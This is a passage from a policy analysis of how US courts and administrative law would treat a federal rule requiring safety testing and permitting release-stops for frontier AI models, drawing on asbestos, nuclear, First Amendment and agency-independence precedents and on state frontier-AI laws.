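In 1981 the Reagan administration repealed a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that carmakers would mostly install belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court overturned the repeal in *State Farm* (1983) because the highway safety agency had never considered simply requiring airbags.

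Judges still use the test from that decision, which Mark and Scher quote. An agency's decision is "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely ignored an important part of the problem;
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence;
- reached a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

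Judges may not strike down a rule just because they would have chosen differently. The test could also help keep the example rule in place, because a later President who wanted to repeal it would have to give reasons that fit the evidence.

### Forty-five years of asbestos rules

The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering asbestos rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act. It reviewed more than 100 studies, held hearings, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, and to cost $450 million to $800 million.

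The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in 1991. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) accepted that asbestos was dangerous and that the EPA could use this law against it. But the law at the time required the "least burdensome" adequate protection, and the agency had compared only two scenarios, one with no further regulation and one with no asbestos manufacturing. It had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save.

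The court found other faults. The EPA counted only the lives saved until 2000, then cited lives that would be saved later to justify very expensive parts of the ban. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each, while the whole ban would cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved. The agency had also refused to assess the likely substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens. It revealed an important method for estimating exposure only after the hearings closed.

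Nakayama (1992) defended the ruling as an example of judges preventing wasteful regulation. Rothschild (2024) emphasizes that the EPA did not try to ban another chemical under this law for decades, and that people came to regard the law as a dead letter. The court's point about substitutes was sound, because replacing asbestos with another carcinogen could have canceled the benefit. But the court had sent the rule back for more work, which the agency evidently decided was not worth doing. Only a ban on new uses of asbestos survived, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*.

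Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, as Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still in use in the United States. Manufacturers had been using it in brakes, gaskets and chlorine production. Industry groups sued because they thought the rule went too far, and unions and health groups sued because they thought it didn't go far enough.

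In June 2025 the Trump administration asked the court to pause the case while the EPA reconsidered the rule, which the agency expected to take about 30 months. The EPA dropped that plan in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025), and later defended the ban in court. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge because none of the groups had shown standing, the right to sue that comes from a concrete injury. The ban remains in force, but the court never decided whether it was lawful, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*.

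The standing requirement favors developers over groups that want stricter AI rules. A plaintiff must show a concrete and imminent injury, which a developer can easily document if a rule delays its model. The Fifth Circuit did not accept general claims of greater exposure even for asbestos, which has killed many people. A group that wants a stricter AI rule would find it harder still to show an imminent injury from a disaster that has never happened, so lawsuits would mostly push an AI agency to do less.

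### What record could support the example rule?

The Fifth Circuit's September 2026 decision in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* makes the wording of the 2016 chemicals law a less attractive model for AI. The court struck down an EPA rule that banned 40 uses of the solvent methylene chloride and restricted 13 others. The process took the agency ten years, according to National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA*.

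The EPA based its limit for short exposures to methylene chloride on one study of 12 people. It based its limit for long exposures on one study of rats and excluded three studies of humans. The Fifth Circuit objected to both choices. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*, the court also held that "unreasonable risk" is a legal standard for judges to interpret and that the law does not authorize a precautionary principle. If Congress told an AI agency to stop models that pose an "unreasonable risk", a judge might likewise decide how much risk is reasonable.

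Judges still defer to agencies on facts. The Fifth Circuit said in 2025 that the end of deference on legal questions did not change this, according to Mondaq's *The 5th Circuit Rejects EPA's Nonattainment Designations in Texas*. The Supreme Court said in a 1983 nuclear waste case that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In 1980 it held that OSHA must find a significant risk before tightening its benzene limit, but could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

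The statute's wording can also help. The law on toxic waste sites covers substances that "may present substantial danger", and the EPA used it in 2024 against two of the "forever chemicals" that persist in the environment. Challengers complained that the agency was relying on mere possibilities of harm, according to OConnell (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington rejected their petitions in August 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. EPA* (2026). Two of the three judges were Trump appointees. But scientists had studied these chemicals for years, so the case does not show that "may" would be enough for a danger with almost no record.

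An AI agency can collect evidence about the steps that could lead from a model to a disaster, even though it has no victims to count. For pathogens, it could use experiments that compare how far novices get with and without the model, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and biologists' testimony about which steps still require laboratory skill. For cyberattacks, it could also cite incidents such as the Hugging Face breach.

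The agency would have to discuss studies that found little danger and explain why it gave them less weight. It also could not rely on several worst-case assumptions combined, according to National Law Review's *The East Fork Decision*. For example, an analysis might assume an unusually skilled attacker, a complete failure of safeguards and an unusually deadly pathogen. If each has a 1-in-10 chance and they are independent, all three occur together in only 1 in 1,000 cases. The agency could still plan for that case, but it would have to say how unlikely it was.

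*Corrosion Proof Fittings* suggests that the agency should compare every option, from reporting and extra safeguards to a limited release, a delay and a ban. It should also consider substitutes, because stopping an American model would achieve much less if users could switch to an equally capable foreign open-weight one.

A duty to run tests is relatively easy to defend because it costs less than a ban and produces the missing evidence. A stop order needs a stronger record, but the agency can base it on what testers found in a particular model. It would then be predicting how people might misuse a capability already observed, which is much easier to defend than a prediction about models in general.

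### Late lawsuits, jury trials and injunctions

The Supreme Court has recently changed when companies can sue, how agencies can fine them, and how far a judge's order reaches.

*Corner Post* (2024) makes older rules easier to challenge. A North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 wanted to challenge a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit card fees. Companies generally have six years to sue, and the Court held that this period starts when the rule first injures the company. A new AI developer could therefore challenge the example rule many years after older companies had adapted to it. Congress can prevent most such suits by setting a short deadline in the statute, as it did for many environmental rules. In 2025 the Court added that a company facing enforcement can usually still dispute the agency's reading of the law, unless Congress has clearly barred it from doing so.

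*Jarkesy* (2024) makes some fines slower to impose. The Securities and Exchange Commission had used an in-house judge to fine a hedge fund manager for fraud, and the Court held that he was entitled to a jury. Emerson (2025), in *The Existential Challenge to the Administrative State*, sees the ruling as one of many that are eroding agencies' power. The ruling may not cover every safety fine, because a fraud case resembles a traditional lawsuit between private parties, and the Court did not overrule a 1977 decision that let OSHA impose workplace safety fines without a jury. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem because the Attorney General would seek its penalties in court. *Jarkesy* concerned fines, so it poses little threat to an order that stops a release.

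*Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, probably wouldn't help regulators defend the example rule much. The Court held that judges generally may not block a policy for everyone when an order protecting the people who sued would be enough. But it left open whether judges can set aside a regulation for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Fifth Circuit did so in *East Fork*. There are also so few frontier developers that each could sue for its own protection. The decision matters more for executive orders, including any that unlawfully restrict AI companies.

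Emerson would go further and limit lawsuits brought before an agency enforces a rule. That would let the rule take effect sooner, but a developer would have to break it, and risk large fines, to find out whether it was valid. When a rule lets an agency stop releases, a fast court decision at the start seems fairer to both sides.

### Are code and model weights speech?

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat different parts of an AI system differently. Training algorithms are probably speech, because people write, read and discuss them. Weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, probably aren't, because they are instructions for a machine and nobody reads them to learn an idea.

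Their main precedent is *Bernstein*. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an arms export license to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A trial judge and then the federal appeals court in California, the Ninth Circuit, held that the program's source code, the text programmers write, was protected speech. The appeals court left open whether object code, the version a computer runs, was also protected. Mark and Scher, who compare object code to weights, mistakenly say the court denied it protection. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision, so *Bernstein* binds no other court.

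Judges have since upheld many restrictions on what code does. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court barred a website from posting software that defeated the copy protection on DVDs, although it accepted that code could be speech. There is even less law on what AI models write. Mark and Scher think this text is probably protected, both as the user's speech and because people have a right to receive information. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a Florida judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

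If a model's weights or outputs are speech, a rule that requires permission before release is a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before the speech occurs. The Supreme Court has allowed licensing systems for films and parades if they have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. The Court demands less of a rule that applies regardless of what the speaker says.

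That distinction also affects how closely a judge examines the rule's purpose. A test of whether a model can break into a computer looks like a test of conduct, so the rule would need only a substantial connection to an important public interest. A test of whether a model writes usable instructions for a weapon depends on the content of the text, so a judge might apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

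Mark and Scher think AI licensing could pass even strict scrutiny. They rely on a 2010 Supreme Court decision that let Congress ban training foreign terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the training would lead to an attack. But the Court stressed that the ban covered only help coordinated with listed groups and left independent speech alone. That weakens the comparison, because a developer that publishes model weights for everyone isn't coordinating with anyone.

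Critics also worry that officials who demand safer answers might also influence the opinions a model expresses, because safety training can change its political slant. Mark and Scher concede that the line between speech and conduct is hard to draw for a system that mostly produces text. The example rule is easier to defend if it covers a short list of weapons and attacks and leaves out vague harms such as "misinformation".

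### Secret research and the H-bomb article

Some people would also restrict AI research, because a published training method could help others build dangerous models. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which defined information about atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material as "restricted data". Such information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works in a private laboratory and has never seen a government document. Congress loosened these rules when it allowed private reactors in 1954.

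In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb worked. Morland had pieced the explanation together without access to classified documents. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked the article because wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. While the magazine appealed, another newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on the law, and the magazine published the article.

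Mark and Scher regard the classification of AI research as a "classic" prior restraint, which is much harder to defend than licensing. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers publish secret documents about the Vietnam War, Justice Stewart wrote that the harm from publication must be "direct, immediate, and irreparable". The judge in the *Progressive* case could point to bombs that had already exploded, but an AI agency would have to make a similar argument about a training method whose dangers were still speculative.

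Secrecy may also work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. Someone who learns how to design a bomb still needs nuclear material to build it, but using a better training method takes only computing power, which companies can rent. The example rule would therefore be safer in court if it covered the release of models but not research papers, and it would probably lose little protection.

### Required publication of safety plans

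The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to say that clients might still owe court costs. A state can generally require a business to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, if the requirement has a reasonable purpose and isn't unduly burdensome.

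*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed that the government's power to require disclosures has limits. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state programs that offered it. The Court held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centers' own, and a controversial subject.

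*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI. A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit blocked that part of the law because it made companies take public positions on contested political questions.

A rule that requires developers to publish their safety tests and results is much like the disclosure requirement upheld in *Zauderer*. A rule that makes a developer declare its model a catastrophic risk is more vulnerable, because experts disagree about whether models pose such a risk. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a similar requirement that companies say their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that financed war in Congo. The agency can get much of what it needs by requiring developers to publish facts and asking for their risk estimates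 confidentially. A developer might still object to submitting the estimates, but it would not have to endorse the government's view publicly.

### What a refused developer is owed

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to use fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Mark and Scher think AI licensing raises few serious due process problems, but they advise officials to say exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

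A developer applying to release a new model may have no property right in a license that officials are free to refuse. It has a stronger claim if the statute requires officials to grant the license once the model passes the tests, or if the model is already on sale. Judges decide how much procedure the developer is due by weighing what it could lose, the chance of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that chance, and the burden on the government.

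When an order puts billions of dollars at stake, due process would normally require notice, disclosure of the main evidence, a chance to answer and a written decision from someone impartial. In an emergency, officials can act before holding a hearing. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous coal mines immediately and gave the owners a prompt hearing afterward. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could work the same way. The hardest cases would involve classified evidence, such as intelligence that a hostile group planned to use the developer's model. A judge could read the evidence in private, but the developer might have to answer accusations it had never seen.

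### A version likely to survive

These precedents suggest the following terms for the example rule:

1. **Tests.** Before releasing a covered model, its developer must test whether the model can substantially help someone make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carry out a destructive cyberattack.
2. **Opinions.** The agency may not consider the model's political or other opinions.
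3. **Reports.** The developer must give the agency its methods and results, and publish a factual summary that omits details useful to attackers.
4. **Deadline.** The agency must decide within 30 days. If it does nothing, the developer may release the model.
5. **Findings.** The agency may stop a release only if evidence about that model shows a serious danger beyond what other available tools already create, and no lesser safeguard is adequate.
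6. **Hearing.** The developer may see the evidence and respond before the order takes effect. In an emergency, the agency may act first but must hold a hearing within five days.
7. **Court.** An order ends after 90 days unless the agency persuades a federal judge to extend it.

The numbers of days are judgment calls. Congress would have to put the court's role in the statute. It should also require that challenges to the rule itself be filed in the appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Otherwise a developer might choose the Fifth Circuit, where *East Fork* is binding.

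The biggest legal doubt is still whether courts would uphold the rule for open-weight models. Publishing weights is more like publishing a book than selling access to a service is, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether to treat it like publishing a book or like selling a service. A judge might also find no compelling interest in preventing a disaster that has never happened, despite good evidence about the model's capabilities.

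The terms that protect developers also create risks. Comparing a model with other available tools is fair, but the agency would lose much of its power once somebody released a similar model abroad. The 30-day deadline keeps officials from blocking a model through delay, but if the agency had too few people to check the tests in time, a dangerous model could be released without anyone in government having decided it was safe.

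## Staffing and directing the agency that enforces it

Under the example rule, officials would have 30 days to decide whether a developer may release a new model. They would need to know enough to judge the developer's tests, and their superiors would need to be willing to act on the results. Since June 2026, Congress has had much less power to protect those superiors from a President who disagrees with them.

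### Why Congress protected some regulators

The President can fire the head of an ordinary department, such as the Secretary of Commerce, at will. But when Congress created a five-member commission to regulate railroads in 1887, it let the President dismiss members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Congress gave the same protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974. It also gave FTC commissioners staggered seven-year terms and let no party hold more than three of the five seats.

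Legislators limited the President's power to remove the leaders of some agencies because they wanted policy to stay fairly steady when the White House changed hands, and because they worried that a President could use regulators to reward friends and punish enemies. More than two dozen agencies came to have this protection, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. The Supreme Court had approved it in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

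### The Slaughter and Cook decisions

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, because keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for him 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so he must be able to dismiss the officials who use it for him. Writing binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and suing companies all count as executive power.

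The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day. In *Trump v. Cook*, it let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while she fights her dismissal over alleged mortgage fraud. The 5–4 majority held that the President must give a governor notice and a hearing before dismissing them. It upheld the governors' removal protection because early Congresses had set up national banks that were largely free of presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies might need a similar precedent from the founding era.

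A new AI regulator would have no such precedent, and it would issue binding orders to private companies. Congress therefore almost certainly can't protect the regulator's leaders from dismissal. This rules out a traditional independent AI commission, but it doesn't affect the FRONTIER Act, which relies on the Commerce Secretary.

The NRC is in much the same position. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists it among the agencies whose members the President can now remove at will, while DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) says only that its commissioners' protection from removal may be vulnerable. Trump had already dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner, in June 2025 without giving a cause.

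*Slaughter* also strengthens the February 2025 order that made independent agencies send their significant rules to OIRA. National Law Review points out that the President can now dismiss a commissioner who refuses to comply. The order applies even to the Federal Reserve when it regulates banks, according to Reg Report's *Trump, in executive order, asserts control over all agencies* (2025).

Congress can still set rules for how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members for a vote, or a supermajority that would need votes from both parties. Either could backfire under the example rule, which lets a developer release its model if the agency does nothing for 30 days. A President who opposed the rule could dismiss enough commissioners to prevent a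 vote, and developers could then release every model after the 30 days.

### Should the President control safety decisions?

Roberts's main argument for presidential control is that voters should know whom to blame, and whom to fire, when officials use power badly. He added that independent agencies are not free of politics, because commissioners who don't fear the President may defer to Congress instead. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, which regulated reactors before the NRC, had to answer to a congressional committee that often pressed it to move faster. Presidential control can also improve safety, since a President can quickly replace an agency head who ignores a danger.

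The argument for insulating the agency from the President is that a precaution usually costs money now, while its benefit may come after the President has left office or never be visible. So a President has reason to approve a popular model and leave the risk to a successor. Slaughter argued that independence lets officials decide on the merits (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Justice Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that a President who can fire commissioners freely can also get around the limit on how many seats one party can hold. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners left, both Republicans.

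Congress gave these agencies great power partly because it expected them to be independent, and the President now controls that power. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned in a separate opinion that a company might survive pressure from one agency but not from several acting together. Anthropic has already faced this kind of pressure from the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. Gorsuch wants judges to limit how much power Congress can delegate, which would protect companies but make the example rule harder to defend.

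The case for insulating the agency from political control is stronger for factual questions than for political choices. The answer to whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen shouldn't change after an election, but an elected official arguably should decide how much of that risk the country accepts.

### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI, now officially named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the closest thing the government has to an enforcer for the example rule. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent director. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

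Former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three senior officials there because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Being closer to the President could bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften CAISI's findings to please the industry, and outsiders can't check whether they have while the findings stay secret.

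The government's 2026 budget gave CAISI up to $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need more than that for the tasks in Trump's 2025 AI plan. Representative Obernolte gave a still higher estimate, reported in FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

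| Budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Funding from Congress for 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| The same, plus part of a federal technology loan | About $15 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal center | $26 million |
| The President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for every assigned task | $84 million |
| Obernolte's estimate | Close to $100 million |

CAISI's British counterpart gets about eight times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead and a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people and leave nothing for computing power. IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than $195,200, which it could do through special hiring authorities.

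IFP's figures are rough and don't cover the example rule. An agency that could stop releases would also need investigators, lawyers, and enough testers to examine several models in the same month. The NRC, by comparison, has a budget of more than $900 million a year.

Even with more money, the government would still depend on the companies. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers, and IFP notes that developers keep much of what they know secret from competitors. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, the federal agency that helps protect power grids and other infrastructure from hackers still had no access to it.

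The NRC can recruit people who learned to run reactors in the Navy or studied them at national laboratories. The government has no frontier AI program on a similar scale, so most people who know how to train the best models work for the companies the agency would regulate. Hiring them would give the agency knowledge it needs, but some would hope to return to those companies later, which would create a conflict of interest. Banning them from returning for several years would reduce that conflict but also put off good candidates.

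IFP supports a nonprofit foundation that could use industry donations to support CAISI's work. That seems reasonable for research fellowships, but a developer should not help pay the people who decide whether it may release a model.

In June the House Science Committee approved a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make CAISI harder to close, but Congress would still have to fund the center every year.

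### Caputo's capability-accountability trap

A more expert agency is also harder to oversee. Government has to become more sophisticated to deal with new technology, but this makes it harder for judges, members of Congress and voters to understand what officials are doing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) calls this the "capability-accountability trap". Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted in a case about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

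Courts and Congress have mostly responded by demanding longer explanations and more procedure. Caputo's example is a recent limit on fine particles in the air. The EPA took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. A judge can check that the agency completed each step even if the judge can't tell whether it chose the right number.

Caputo thinks the Supreme Court has correctly diagnosed this problem and chosen a harmful remedy. *Slaughter* makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision, and *Loper Bright* returns legal questions to judges. But these changes also weaken expert agencies just as the government needs more expertise. He would instead use AI to help overseers search large records and find the assumptions behind a decision. He proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI themselves:

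- An agency would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, versions and test results.
- If an update changed the system enough to amend the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through new procedures.
- Judges would defer to an agency that had properly audited its system, instead of deferring to its general expertise.

If officials used an AI system to read thousands of a model's answers and flag any that gave useful instructions for making a weapon, their file would show how often the system agreed with human experts. A developer could use that file to challenge a stop order, and a judge could check the audit without learning biology.

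Caputo's proposal has a particular weakness when the subject is AI, because the agency might have to buy its system from a developer it regulates or from a rival of the developer whose model it is judging. An audit also can't show whether the President told officials to ignore the result. The proposal would make technical decisions easier to check, but someone in government would still need enough skill to tell a good audit from a bad one.

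### Was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission too cautious?

An agency with money, experts and legal power can still make poor decisions by being too cautious. Critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for decades, making reactors so slow and expensive to license that Americans burned more coal and gas, which cause deadly air pollution.

NuScale, which designs small reactors, is a common example. It spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for NRC review, although some of that paid for engineering it would have needed anyway. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC certified the design in January 2023. The NRC charged applicants around $300 per hour of staff time, so NuScale paid both to answer each extra question and to have the NRC review the answer.

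In a May 2025 order, Trump complained that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC took about four years to license them, and building them took more than a decade and cost over twice the original budget. Between 2012 and 2018 the commission licensed 14 new reactors, including these two. Companies abandoned or never started the other 12, mostly because construction was expensive and natural gas was cheap.

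In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and other researchers at MIT attributed more than half of the increase in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. But the effect of regulation is hard to separate from other causes, because some supervisors were there to make sure the work met NRC standards. The licensing record also leaves out designs that companies never submitted because they expected a long review.

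The NRC has sometimes been too lenient. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection. Workers later found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision.

On balance, the evidence supports the charge that the NRC added cost and delay, but not the claim that it was the main reason Americans stopped building reactors.

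### Why a safety agency may say no too often

An official who wants to avoid blame has a reason to ask for one more study before approving a reactor. If the reactor melts down, everyone will know who approved it. Delaying a safe reactor may also kill people, through pollution from the coal plant that stays open, but nobody can identify them or connect their deaths to the decision. Economists have long made the same criticism of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because patients who die waiting for a drug are less visible than patients whom a drug kills.

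This pressure has limits. Companies complain loudly about delay, and in 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by about a third because he thought it overregulated the industry.

An AI agency might face stronger pressure to approve models. Millions of customers notice when a model they use disappears, while officials have not yet seen an AI catastrophe that would make them fear approving a dangerous one. After an accident, that could change quickly, and officials might refuse models that could have sped up medical research. The patients who would have benefited would never know what they had missed.

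### The nuclear reforms of 2024 and 2025

Congress tried to correct the balance with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to add to its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society. It cut the hourly fee for advanced reactor applicants by more than half and let the commission hire specialists faster and pay them more. It also set a 25-month deadline for deciding some applications to build reactors at existing nuclear sites.

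Trump went further in May 2025, ordering the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits and cut staff. He gave it until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. In another order, he told the Energy Department to approve some test reactors without an NRC license.

Reviews have become faster. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, nine months less than planned. It will take much longer to learn whether faster reviews miss safety problems, because serious reactor accidents are rare.

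In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed some of their data. The example rule's 30-day limit may carry a similar risk. It would be safer if Congress let officials extend the limit once, with published reasons, when a developer hands over incomplete results.

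The ADVANCE Act is a better model than the orders because it both required the NRC to work faster and made it more able to do so. The orders required faster decisions from a smaller staff, and the President can now dismiss commissioners who think a particular review needs more time.

### What can still protect judgments about safety

Congress could fund an AI agency through fees. In 1992 it let the FDA charge drug companies in return for faster reviews. The FDA hired more reviewers, and typical approval times fell by about half over the next decade. However, fees give an agency only limited independence. The NRC collects most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. An AI agency funded by only a few frontier developers might also worry about losing one of them. A fixed annual charge set by statute would be safer than an hourly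 fee or a negotiated payment.

Congress could also require officials to publish their findings by a set date, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The President could still dismiss the agency's head and order a different decision. But the new head would have to explain that decision in light of the published findings, and a judge could strike down a stop order that the evidence didn't support. The courts would protect developers better than the public, because judges rarely review a decision not to act.

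A statute that imposes a specific duty can help when an agency fails to act. The NRC stopped reviewing a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, a project President Obama opposed. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered it to resume because the law required a decision and the commission still had about $11 million to spend on the review. The staff finished their safety report, but Congress provided no more money, and the review stalled again. The example rule could require officials to hold back any model that fails a named test. But a plaintiff would need standing to enforce that duty in court, and a state storing nuclear waste can establish standing more easily than a group worried about an AI model.

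Scientific boards can put a technical judgment on the record before political officials decide. Congress gave the NRC's board of reactor safety advisers a statutory role in 1957, when it served the Atomic Energy Commission, so when Trump ordered the board cut back in 2025, he had to leave it the minimum the law requires. Boards that rely on a department head's goodwill have less protection. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines.

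*Slaughter* may leave room for a stronger board. Roberts distinguished the power to sue companies from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress make laws. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) concludes that the President might be unable to dismiss the heads of legislative-branch agencies at will. Congress could therefore set up a small board in the legislative branch, alongside GAO, with a legal right to test frontier models and publish what it finds. The Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to stop a release and would have to answer the board in public.

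Such a board would be useful even to a President who wanted strict rules, because its findings would help defend a stop order in court. The board could not stop a release itself, and Congress could defund it as easily as it defunded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

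## State laws, federal preemption and liability

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have. A state legislature can protect its residents' safety without a specific grant of power, whereas Congress can act only under powers listed in the Constitution. States also write most of the law on compensation for injuries, so they largely decide what a developer would owe after an accident.

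### The three frontier safety laws

All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety plan. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains that in California the plan must cover how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it would reduce that risk, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a new model.

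| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
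| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million |

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that the bill passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards.

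None of the three laws gives officials the power to approve or stop a release. The developer sets its own thresholds for danger and risks a fine mainly for hiding or misstating information or departing from its own plan. The fines are also small. Even a $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin.

There is little enforcement to judge so far. California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53. New York's Attorney General set up an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. The state has also opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against a company that failed to register.

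The laws still reach well beyond the three states. New York's law covers models that developers build, deploy or operate there, wherever the company is headquartered. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. A developer therefore can't easily avoid them.

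### What limits a state

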